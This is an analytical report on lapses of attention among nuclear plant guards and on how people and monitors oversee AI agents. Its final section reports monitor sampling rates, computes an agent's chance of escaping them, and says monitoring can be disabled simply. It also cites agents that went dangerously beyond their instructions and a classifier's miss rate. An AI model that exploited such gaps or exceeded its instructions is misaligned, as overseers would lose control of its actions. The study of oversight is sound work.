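The first officer to arrive took a phone call in his vehicle and told investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender. He did not secure the area or draw his weapon, and a supervisor had to take over. POGO argues in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that the site fired the one guard who had done his job by apprehending the protesters. The protesters had already passed all three fences before any officer reached them.

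### Cameras, nuisance alarms and a new display

One fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months. According to an American Institute of Physics report on a hearing that September, two cameras had been out; one only needed switching back on, and the other took 24 hours to repair. Repairs could wait because Y-12, unlike another NNSA site, Pantex in Texas, did not class its cameras as critical equipment.

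Another security feature, which the inspector general does not name, would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but it was also not working, and nobody knew for how long. When staff tested the equipment, they checked only that a device was sending a feed, not that all its functions worked. Peach Bottom's radio calls had a similar weakness, because they confirmed that somebody answered but not that the guard had been awake a minute earlier.

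Where equipment was broken, the site relied on substitutes, such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm went off. This added work to every nuisance alarm, because someone had to go and rule out an intruder. Guards often found out that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it. A senior NNSA security official told the inspector general that overuse of such substitutes, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. Oak Ridge Today reported that members of Congress also heard that frequent false alarms set off by animals might have "numbed" the guards.

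This is plausible and matches what people did in Bliss's alarm experiment. But nobody quoted in these accounts gave an alarm rate for the nights before the intrusion, or showed that guards responded less as false alarms became more common.

The site's main contractor offered another explanation, according to *At Oak Ridge* (Schneider, 2014). It said the plant had switched in May 2012 to a new alarm system called Argus, which displayed a lot of text, while the old system had a simpler touch screen. The alarm station operator on duty that night had received several hours of training but was still getting used to Argus. The contractor had not updated the documents telling operators how to respond to alarms. It was trying to keep its contract at the time, so it had a reason to blame a difficult transition, but admitting that the documents were outdated went against its own interest. An NNSA spokesman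 said Argus had received all the alarms, which means the breakdown came after detection.

A federal letter that assigned preliminary blame to both contractors also called the plans for responding to multiple alarms inadequate, according to another Oak Ridge Today article. Several alarms close together can indicate someone moving through the fences, or the deliberate "alarm stacking" that the NRC warns about. An operator who deals with each alarm separately may dismiss them all as nuisance alarms and miss the pattern.

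NNSA's high ratings for security at Y-12 had reflected none of these problems. The ratings used quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments. A DOE review in May 2012 found a high probability that the systems would detect intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. Federal officials received a daily list of faulty equipment but did not assess the combined effect of the faults. They told the inspector general that, under NNSA's "eyes on, hands off" approach to contractors, they could not force repairs as long as a substitute was in place.

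### The leaked test

DOE sent inspectors to Y-12 a month after the intrusion to test what the guards knew and could do. The night before a written test, an inspector found a copy in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), DOE had sent the test and its answers to the site's main contractor to check for accuracy. The contractor forwarded them to the guards' employer, and supervisors there passed the test on to many of the people it was meant to test.

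The supervisors said they had mistaken the document for a training aid, although its heading clearly identified it as a test. One officer had warned colleagues by email that it would not be a good idea to have the questions in hand during an audit. The inspector general found no direct evidence of intent to cheat but doubted the explanations. DOE's inspectors rewrote the test.

They had needed the contractor's help because federal security staff at many sites did not know enough about guard operations to check the questions themselves. In 2004 the inspector general had already reported that guards at Y-12 saw computer simulations of a performance test beforehand, and had received information about similar improprieties going back to the mid-1980s. Such a leak is worse than having no test, because it would produce high scores that managers might believe.

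### Guards who slept and guards who discounted alarms

The guards in the Peach Bottom video had stopped paying attention altogether, and a loud enough alert would probably have regained their attention. The officers at Y-12 were awake and had already been alerted. They had evidence of an intrusion in front of them but settled on a harmless explanation or did not look closely, and they might have dismissed another alarm as well.

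A guard can discount an alarm because of a reasonable belief that it is harmless. Suppose intruders cause one alarm in 100,000 at a site, and a cluster of alarms is 100 times as likely with an intruder present as without one. After a cluster, the odds of a real intrusion are still only about one in 1,000, so the guard is right to think that an animal or a worker is more likely to be the cause. But looking out of a window takes a few seconds, and missing an intruder at a uranium store is far more than 1,000 times as bad as losing those seconds, so it is a mistake not to check.

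The two problems also need different checks. A radio call would not have exposed the problem at Y-12, because the officers were all awake and able to answer. The men in the Peach Bottom ready room had no alarms to decide on, so a review of alarm decisions would have revealed nothing about them. Peach Bottom needed to make its guards visible to supervisors and give them less time sitting still, while Y-12 needed working cameras and fewer nuisance alarms. By mid-2013, Y-12 had repaired or replaced cameras and sensors, put more staff in its central alarm station and begun trying to reduce false and nuisance alarms, according to *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013).

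### How common are such lapses?

Investigators examined these two sites because something had already gone wrong there, so the cases can't show how often guards lapse at nuclear sites in general. They do show that at least ten guards on one Peach Bottom team were inattentive between March and August 2007. Inattentive guards were also found at Indian Point and Beaver Valley that year, so the problem was not confined to one plant.

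Even for Peach Bottom, nobody can calculate a rate of lapses, because one guard filmed when he had the chance and there is no record of how many hours he spent in the ready room without seeing a lapse. The NRC's special team reported finding no inattentive guards on the other three security teams. It relied on interviews and documents, but interviews with the filmed team had also turned up no lapses, so the finding does not show that the other teams were attentive. The NRC team's unannounced night visits are better evidence, but by then the whole plant knew that inspectors were looking for sleeping guards.

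The Y-12 case involved only one real intrusion. By the reasoning used earlier for seeded tests, one miss in one attempt is compatible with a site that detects and stops up to 95% of intruders. Several officers failed that night, which suggests that the causes went beyond one careless guard. Their failures were not independent tests, however, because the officers shared the same broken cameras, nuisance alarms and belief about maintenance workers.

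Hindsight also affects how the officers' decisions look, because the investigators knew which alarms were real. If officers had often silenced alarms without looking on earlier nights, and animals had caused them all, no one would have investigated. The guards also relied heavily on mobile phones instead of the recorded radio system, so the inspector general lacked a full record even of the night of the intrusion. To learn how often guards dismissed alarms without checking, DOE would have had to compare alarm logs with camera recordings from nights without an intrusion.

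## How nuclear security staff are inspected

The NRC regulates American nuclear power plants, but not Y-12. It makes the rules for the plants' guards and checks whether licensees follow them. Some rules are meant to keep guards alert, for example by limiting their hours. Others require colleagues and supervisors to watch for problems. The inspections mostly cover other matters, such as searches at the gate, computer security and the plan for fighting off an attack.

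### Rules for every shift

A nuclear power plant has a central and a secondary alarm station, and federal rules require at least one qualified person in each at all times. The second station lets the plant respond if attackers disable the first. It also gives the plant another chance to catch an alarm, provided the second operator doesn't assume the first has dealt with it. Every guard on duty must be able to contact an alarm station at any moment, according to the NRC's *Security Officer Attentiveness* (2007), the bulletin that followed the Peach Bottom video.

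Part 26 of the NRC's regulations limits guards and alarm station operators to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days. They must have at least 10 hours off between shifts, or eight when a crew is changing its schedule, and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. Guards on 12-hour shifts must also average at least three days off a week, which limits them to an average of 48 hours of work. A licensee can instead keep average hours to 54 a week over periods of up to six weeks. During the first 60 days of a plant outage, the minimum for guards is four days off in every 15.

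These limits protect guards against sleep loss but do little about the decline in vigilance within a single watch. Part 26 would allow a guard to spend a whole 12-hour shift at one screen, while European airport screeners have to stop after 20 minutes.

Licensees must also run a behavioural observation programme, which trains staff to recognise and report worrying changes in a colleague's behaviour. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC extended the duty to report from supervisors to everyone who can enter the plant without an escort. The programme is mainly meant to find people who have become untrustworthy or unfit for work. It is less suited to finding a guard who naps on every night shift, because that guard's behaviour has not changed. It also fails if colleagues protect the guard, which the NRC calls complicity.

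When licensees find an inattentive guard, they record it in a security log, which inspectors review. An empty log may mean that no guards were inattentive, or that nobody caught the ones who were. The NRC also collects a quarterly security figure from each plant, but that figure measures how often the intrusion detection equipment is available, not how well anyone watches it.

### Scheduled inspections

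Until July 2026 the NRC inspected plant security under 11 procedures. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper for the agency's commissioners, put direct inspection time at 287 hours a year for a typical plant. Mock attacks took almost half of those hours. Inspectors spent an average of eight hours a year on the fitness-for-duty programme, which covers drug testing and fatigue.

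The NRC's 2008 review of the Peach Bottom case noted that none of the 11 inspection procedures in use in 2007 explained how to detect inattentiveness, but that they did require inspectors to watch guards throughout the plant by day and night, interview them at their posts, and check their working hours. An inspector who followed the procedures could therefore come across a sleeping guard by chance.

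Resident inspectors, who work full-time at a plant, have a better chance of finding inattentive guards because they sometimes work nights and weekends and pass guards while on other business. At Crystal River in Florida, a senior resident inspector and a plant employee were looking at equipment when they found an inattentive armed guard in a staging area.

The 2008 review team recommended changes to help inspectors find such guards. The NRC rewrote its fatigue rules that year and later adjusted its security procedures, but the staff paper describes the inspection programme as largely consistent from 2010 onward. The NRC's *Security Operations* (2026), the procedure that resident inspectors have used since 1 July 2026, also contains no instructions for detecting inattentiveness.

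That procedure requires inspectors to observe at least two security activities a year. It suggests six: alarm station work, patrols, equipment tests and three kinds of search. An inspector could therefore meet the requirement for years without entering an alarm station. Inspectors who choose alarm station work look for extra duties that could interfere with the operator's work. This check is useful because people in the flight simulator experiments missed far more of the automation's failures when they had other tasks.

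The procedure is less useful for finding people who are asleep or distracted. Inspectors are supposed to coordinate with the licensee where necessary to see important activities, and to ask a guard who is about to carry out a search to discuss where they will stand. This makes sense for checking whether guards know how to do their jobs, but a guard who expects an inspector will almost certainly be awake.

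### How many visits it takes to catch a sleeping guard

Suppose a guard is asleep for a fraction s of the shift, and a supervisor arrives at random times. On a fraction w of visits, the guard has enough warning to wake up. If the visits are independent, the chance that n of them catch the guard at least once is:

1 − [1 − s(1 − w)]ⁿ

A guard who is asleep 5% of the time sleeps for 36 minutes of a 12-hour shift. Two visits without warning have a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²) of catching the guard asleep. Reaching a 95% chance requires 59 visits, which takes 30 shifts at two visits per shift. The table shows how quickly warnings reduce the chance of catching the guard.

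| Visits with enough warning to wake up | Chance of catching the guard in one shift | Visits needed for a 95% chance | Shifts needed, at two visits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.75% | 59 | 30 |
| 50% | 4.9% | 119 | 60 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 598 | 299 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 5,990 | 2,995 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A guard who works four shifts a week takes about a year and a half to complete 299 shifts. If guards had warning of 50% of visits instead of 90%, each visit would be five times as likely to succeed. A supervisor would therefore usually gain more from arriving unnoticed than from visiting more often.

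An inspector can also visit many guards instead of visiting one guard many times. If each of 20 guards is independently asleep 5% of the time, a surprise visit to all of them finds at least one asleep with probability 64%. A tour of three posts, like the one at Peach Bottom in 2007, would find one only 14% of the time, even if nobody had warning. Finding no sleeping guards on such a tour is very weak evidence that the guards stay awake.

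Checking video recordings avoids both the warning and the delay. A supervisor could review 59 random moments from several weeks of recordings in a morning, with the same 95% chance of catching the guard. The camera would have to show clearly whether the guard was asleep. Guards who knew about it might behave differently, which would be part of its value.

### Mock attacks

Since 2005, federal law has required the NRC to test each plant with a mock attack, which the NRC calls a force-on-force inspection, at least once every three years. Inspectors first study the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses in the plant's defences, with advice from serving members of the military's Special Operations Command. Mock attackers with simulated weapons try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent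 fuel.

The plant's usual guards continue to protect it during the exercise, while a second group of guards, who know an attack is coming, fights the mock attackers. The exercise can therefore test the guards' positions, training and tactics, but not whether an alarm station operator would notice an intruder at four in the morning after months without a real alarm. The officers at Y-12 failed at the earlier stage of noticing intruders.

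The NRC ran 33 exercises in 2025, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The guards defended the site effectively in 30. In one, the attackers reached some but not all of the equipment they needed, and in two the guards did not carry out their defence effectively. Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year.

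Earlier results were much worse. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the attackers, although their owners had strengthened security beforehand. He accepts that performance has improved significantly since then. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger security.

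### Inspections after an event

The NRC chooses among three kinds of team for a reactive inspection, depending on how serious, complex and poorly understood the event is. A special inspection is the smallest response. An augmented inspection team brings in specialists from headquarters or other regions. For the most serious events, the agency can send an incident investigation team whose members had no significant role in overseeing the plant.

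The NRC sent an augmented inspection team to Peach Bottom in 2007. Agents from its Office of Investigations, which looks into deliberate wrongdoing, helped with the interviews. Such a team establishes what happened and how the licensee responded, and leaves decisions about violations to a later inspection. The follow-up inspection made a potentially serious finding about the inattentive guards and the failure of the behavioural observation programme. The NRC also sent Exelon a letter confirming the corrections the company had promised, and increased its oversight for 2008. If a licensee breaks the promises in such a letter, the agency can issue a binding order.

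A reactive team can look for one problem and demand the relevant records, so it is better placed to explain a lapse than inspectors on a scheduled visit. But someone has to discover the lapse first, as a guard with a camera did at Peach Bottom.

### Grades and penalties

The NRC grades most inspection findings at power plants by colour. Green means very low importance for safety or security, White means low to moderate, Yellow means substantial and Red means high. The NRC usually takes no further action after a licensee corrects a Green finding. For more serious findings, it may carry out further inspections and, in the worst cases, order the plant to shut.

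The NRC uses a separate severity scale, from Level IV (least serious) to Level I (most serious), for violations that the colours do not fully cover, such as deliberate misconduct or obstruction of its oversight. The agency can respond with a notice of violation, a fine, or an order that changes, suspends or revokes a licence. In 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because licensed operators had slept on duty in the control room.

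The colours indicate how much a problem weakened security, not how easily it could happen again. All eight ineffective mock attacks from 2018 to 2025 received Green findings. An incident in which one guard fell asleep is also likely to receive a Green finding if other guards were available to respond, even if nobody knows how often that guard sleeps.

### Counting inattentive guards

The NRC's *Power Reactor Inattentive Officer Findings* lists 26 cases: 24 Green findings, one White finding and one Severity Level III violation. The cases are dated from 15 February 2004 to 16 October 2007, but these seem to be the dates when a panel reviewed the findings, so some of the lapses probably happened earlier. The total excludes Peach Bottom, one of five cases that were still undecided.

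Only 14 of the 26 summaries use the word "inattentive". Another ten describe an armed guard who was not immediately able to respond or not readily available, and who may have been asleep or just in the wrong place. One describes a missed patrol, and the last mentions only the guard's duties. Only one of the 26 cases happened in an alarm station, at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois. Most of the cases therefore involve guards who were waiting to respond or watching an area, not people at monitoring consoles.

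There were about 65 power plant sites at the time, so each site averaged one finding every nine years. The list counts only the cases that somebody discovered, reported and turned into a finding, so this figure is not the rate of lapses.

Findings rose from four or five a year in 2004–2006 to 12 in the first nine and a half months of 2007. Nine of the 12 came before the NRC heard about the Peach Bottom video in September, so the publicity cannot explain most of the increase. Guards may have become less attentive, or licensees and inspectors may have become better at noticing inattention.

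### Bulletin 2007-01

On 12 December 2007 the NRC addressed its bulletin on attentiveness to power plants and to Category I fuel facilities, which handle material such as highly enriched uranium, and gave them 60 days to reply. It cited incidents at several sites in which guards had got around management controls, managers had not dealt with complaints, and colleagues had not reported misconduct. The agency thought that none of the incidents had seriously weakened security by itself, but that together they showed a negative trend across the country. It asked five questions:

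1. How does the licensee prevent, identify, record and correct inattentiveness, including cases in which guards help one another to hide it?
2. How does it make sure that staff report security concerns and know that they will not face retaliation?
3. How do managers check that people follow the behavioural observation programme?
4. What did the licensee's own assessments of these matters find in the past two years, and what changed as a result?
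5. How does it judge whether its oversight of contractors is effective?

Under the first question, the NRC asked about job rotation, radio checks and other stimuli to keep guards alert. It also asked about temperature, humidity, lighting and noise, and about monitoring by supervisors, colleagues and video cameras. These were examples rather than new requirements. Several addressed weaknesses at Peach Bottom. Rotation and short interruptions also have some support from laboratory experiments.

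The bulletin's questions did not cover the most useful measurements, such as the share of radio calls that guards failed to answer, or the number of unannounced visits and how many times someone was found inattentive during them. A licensee could describe a full set of controls without showing that any of them worked. Exelon had done much the same at Peach Bottom a few months earlier.

The NRC sent follow-up questions before closing the matter. *Closeout of Security Bulletin 2007-01 "Security Officer Attentiveness"*, a template for its final letters, states that the licensee described its controls in detail, that NRC staff judged the answers adequate, and that the agency wanted no further action. It mentions no test results, so it shows that the NRC considered licensees' plans acceptable, but not that guards became more attentive.

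### Results from 2025

The NRC completed 162 security inspections in 2025, including six at fuel facilities, and made 64 findings. Of these, 57 were Green findings, five were Severity Level IV violations and two were more serious violations. Findings fell by 48% from 2024, while inspections fell by 10%, from 180, so findings per inspection fell by about 42%.

Better security may explain some of the decline, but the inspections also changed. In June 2025 the NRC told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items each procedure required, unless a licensee's poor performance justified more. Inspectors who examine fewer items will usually find fewer problems. The agency attributes the decline largely to fewer findings in three areas, including cybersecurity, and to its shift towards inspections based on risk and performance.

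The cybersecurity inspection procedure produced 41 of the 61 findings at power plants. The other ten procedures produced 20, including five from mock attacks and one from fitness-for-duty inspections. Inspectors completed the security training procedure 27 times without a finding. The public figures have no category for inattentiveness, and the NRC keeps the details of security findings confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of the 20 involved a sleeping or distracted guard.

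One 2025 case involved a reactor operator rather than a guard. The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions* (2025) reports that the operator, who was responsible for the controls in the Unit 1 control room at Arkansas Nuclear One, deliberately visited internet sites unrelated to work "hundreds of times" while on watch. In March 2025, the agency issued Severity Level III notices to both the operator and the licensee, Entergy.

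The case shows that an operator can be repeatedly distracted in a staffed control room without falling asleep or leaving the post. The NRC based the violation on his breach of a plant procedure, so it does not establish that he missed anything. His hundreds of visits could be counted because browsing leaves electronic records, whereas daydreaming for the same amount of time would leave none.

### The 2026 cuts to inspections

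In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules and inspections. On 3 February 2026 the agency's staff proposed cutting direct security inspection from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, a reduction of 41–48%. The table groups the staff's figures by subject.

| Subject | Existing hours a year | Proposed hours a year |
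|---|---|---|
| Mock attacks | 131 | 48–69 |
| Eight procedures covering guards, equipment and access | 116 | 80 |
| Cybersecurity | 35 | 21 |
| Accounting for nuclear material | 5 | Only when needed |
| Total | 287 | 149–170 |

The mock attacks account for more than half of the cut. Inspection time for guards, equipment and access falls by 31%. Even this figure may overstate the change, because the staff compared the usual hours under the old programme with the minimum hours under the new one. For example, the resident inspectors' new procedure counts as 16 hours in the proposal but has a budget of 16 to 24 hours.

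The staff argued that the old programme focused on individual legal requirements rather than a plant's overall security. They wanted inspectors to spend more of their time watching people work, avoid repeating checks, and travel less. They acknowledged that inspectors might miss more violations in lower-risk areas and might not visit some areas at regular intervals.

The commissioners approved most of the plan in early April. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the changes preserve the goals of inspection while using about half the resources. Two new procedures replaced the eight in the table. Resident inspectors carry out one, and regional security specialists the other.

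Lyman objects that resident inspectors are already overwhelmed and lack specialised security training. The staff had said the residents would need limited training for the new work, but the procedure the NRC issued in June lists none. However, residents have an advantage over specialists in finding inattentive guards, because specialists arrive on a known date. The NRC could use this advantage by having residents visit alarm stations at unpredictable times, which would require little specialist knowledge.

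The NRC's staff had proposed that the agency run two mock attacks in each three-year inspection. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners instead kept one, plus an NRC inspection of an exercise run by the licensee. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the agency plans only to observe one licensee-run exercise.

They also agreed to stop treating an ineffective exercise as a violation in itself. The staff argued that pauses and simulated weapons can distort the result, and that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged people to argue about winning and losing instead of fixing weaknesses. The staff write in their paper that the annual report to Congress will have to change because it will have no formal outcomes to include. The public will therefore lose one of the few measures of how well guards perform.

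Licensees can now also write the scenarios for NRC-run exercises, using targets and routes of attack that the NRC selects, but the NRC must approve the scenarios. NRC staff expected most licensees to choose this option. It could encourage licensees to explore their own weaknesses, but it also gives them a chance to make the test easier. The TSA's tests of itself seem to have overstated its screeners' performance, and guard supervisors at Y-12 gave a written test to the people who were about to take it.

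Lyman calls the plan to replace NRC-run exercises legally dubious. By law, the Commission "shall conduct" security evaluations that include mock attacks, and must reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the results. The NRC could argue that observing and assessing a licensee's exercise still counts as conducting an evaluation. But observing does less to prevent a conflict of interest, because the licensee would be testing its own guards. The commissioners asked for a transition plan by June 2028 and told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declined significantly. The NRC may find such a decline harder to detect with fewer inspections and no formal exercise results.

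### The proposed rule of June 2026

On 23 June 2026 the NRC also proposed replacing many detailed requirements in its security rules with performance standards. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that the rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026).

Two of the changes concern fatigue. Licensees could use alternative limits on working hours during "sequestration events", when staff have to stay at the plant. They would also stop sending the NRC an annual report on fatigue management, which includes how often they waived the normal limits. The first change is easier to justify, because a plant cut off by an emergency still needs guards. The second would make it harder for the agency to notice a plant that relied heavily on tired staff, unless an inspector happened to examine its records.

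In its Federal Register proposal, the NRC (2026) estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. The agency says the rules would still provide reasonable assurance of safety and security.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replies that the aim is simply to save plant owners money. Its strongest objection is that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It also opposes letting owners replace their armed guards with local police, who may arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. Relying on police would make the alarm station more important, because police cannot set off until an operator there recognises the attack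 and calls them. The public comment period closed on 27 July, and the rule was still a proposal when Lyman criticised it on 10 September.

### How Britain divides the work

In Britain, a specialised police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, provides the armed guards at many civil nuclear sites. The company that runs the site must still produce a security plan for the Office for Nuclear Regulation to approve. Since 2017 the regulator has judged these plans mainly by the outcomes they achieve instead of prescribing each measure, and the NRC now proposes a similar approach.

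Using police gives the site's owner less control over the armed guards and less opportunity to hide their lapses. But police officers can lose vigilance on a quiet night shift just as company guards can, and a regulator that judges outcomes still needs a way to measure whether people are paying attention.

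## Studies of people overseeing AI agents

Most of what outsiders know about the people who oversee AI agents comes from AI companies, whereas nuclear regulators publish their inspection procedures and count their findings. The companies' information covers dedicated staff, who review alerts about agents that other people or automated tests are running, and users, who approve, interrupt and check agents they started themselves. Nearly all the measurements are of users.

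### Who reviews the alerts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI monitors to check its internal traffic. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, one monitor covers every response with extended reasoning from common agent programs, but not the prompts that led to it. Another covers prompts and responses together, but only for a sample. The sample includes 25% of "impactful" tool calls from common coding agents (a tool call is an action such as running a command), 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest.

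A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to human reviewers. A trajectory is the record of what an agent did during a task. The reviewers are AI control researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

Fifty a week is far fewer than the 30 alerts an hour in the earlier examples. One researcher reviewing all of them in a 40-hour week could spend 48 minutes on each. Long watches and crowded queues are therefore unlikely to affect these reviewers much, and the greater risk is that a bad trajectory never reaches them. If the monitor samples tool calls independently, an agent that makes one harmful call in the category sampled at 25% has a 75% chance of escaping that monitor, and an agent that makes 100 harmful calls in the category sampled at 0.2% has an 82% chance. The monitor that reads responses without prompts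 might still catch some of these.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all agent use and can be disabled in simple ways. The specific weaknesses appear only in the unredacted version of the report. The company also disclosed a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

An outsider can't judge the reviewers from the weekly total of 50 trajectories alone, because it doesn't show how many people share the work, how long they spend on each trajectory, or how many of the 50 are real problems. The filter should make real problems more common among the 50 than among the raw alerts, which would help reviewers stay willing to report them. Measuring how many problems the reviewers miss would require a seeded test or a second review.

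In the security incident described in the last part of this section, on-call staff and incident responders investigated when a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to OpenAI's technical report. People on call don't have to stare at a quiet screen, so the vigilance decrement matters less for them, but they can still wrongly decide that an alert is harmless.

### Users who approve their own agents

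Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs the user's approval for each action by default. Users can also let it act without approval, and can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, including 500,000 sessions in one analysis. It also used 998,481 tool calls that customers' own software made through Anthropic's public interface.

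New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often. They did so in around 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving every step and instead watching for moments when they need to intervene. The rise in interruptions supports this interpretation but could have other causes. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it starts, so part of the rise may come from users interrupting actions they would previously have refused. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and these need more correction.

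The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore reflect which people keep using the tool that heavily, rather than a change in each person.

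The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who watched a 45-minute turn from start to finish would be watching for longer than the half hour in which most of the decline Mackworth measured took place. Anthropic later reported that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so overseeing an agent is already a large part of some people's jobs.

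The pattern was similar for the customers' agents, with some human involvement apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. The figures also don't measure what the person did, so someone who reads every command counts the same as someone who clicks "approve" without looking.

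### What an approval rate can show

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company cites "approval fatigue" as a reason for offering an alternative, but the acceptance rate alone is not clear evidence of fatigue, since attentive users would also accept most requests if most were acceptable.

Researchers can't judge how well a user reviews an agent's requests from the approval rate alone. They also need to know which requests deserved refusal. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user should refuse 70. A perfect reviewer refuses those 70 and approves 93%. A user who refuses 7% at random, without reading anything, also approves 93% but catches only about five of the 70. If only ten requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and a user who approved 93% would be refusing at least 60 harmless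 requests.

A change in behaviour is more informative than a single rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, or spend no more time when the agent's work becomes more complex. Even these signs can have innocent explanations, since a programmer who has approved the same test command 50 times has good reason to recognise it quickly.

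Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most permission requests with an AI classifier that blocks actions the user doesn't appear to have authorised. The company tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

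Anthropic says that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier is arguably a step backwards. It is unknown whether the classifier is worse than the approvals people actually give. The 52 actions can't be used to calculate a human miss rate to compare with the classifier's 17%, because an employee refused each action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that everyone overlooked.

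### Experiments with planted mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in an agent's work to measure directly what people missed. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or after the AI had done well for a while. Some knew they were checking less, while others realised only when something went wrong. One of them discovered that the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

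In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed a supplied check and a comment revealed the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the check. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

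People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. The researchers traced how far each person got.

| Stage reached on silent-defect tasks | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied check | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
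| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects without going through these stages. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown it immediately, because the total should be zero.

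Inattentiveness, defined as deciding without examining the item, explains at most six of the 43 failures. In the others, people examined the code but usually tested the wrong thing, and a few saw evidence of the defect without understanding it. An employer who saw these misses in a log and disciplined the reviewers for inattention would be wrong about the cause of most of them.

Records of activity were also a poor guide to whether people had noticed the defect. When people fixed it, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate the two outcomes, but time on task did. People spent 10.8 minutes on the task when they recognised the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though the longer figure presumably includes time spent repairing the code.

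Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. These results fit Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs to know the underlying job.

Detection rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after people had seen how their first solutions did. Every participant received both feedback and practice, so either may have helped. A visible failure also seemed to help briefly. People fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because those 11 defects came from only six people.

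The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so rarity can't explain the misses. People reviewing real agents would encounter problems much less often, and the experiments on rare targets suggest they would miss a larger share of them.

Dissanayake and colleagues cite two other experiments from 2026 with similar findings. Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers were poor and overconfident judges of test conditions written by a language model. Fan and colleagues linked repeated checking of coding assistants to mental load and fatigue. All this work concerns people producing code, and there is still no comparable experiment on dedicated staff who review alerts about other people's agents.

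### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each review tires the reviewer, sending more alerts could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this using a computer simulation, without human reviewers.

Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval, or dangerous enough to block. He counted the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The system sent every action above a chosen threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of judging a dangerous action correctly depended on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

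r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

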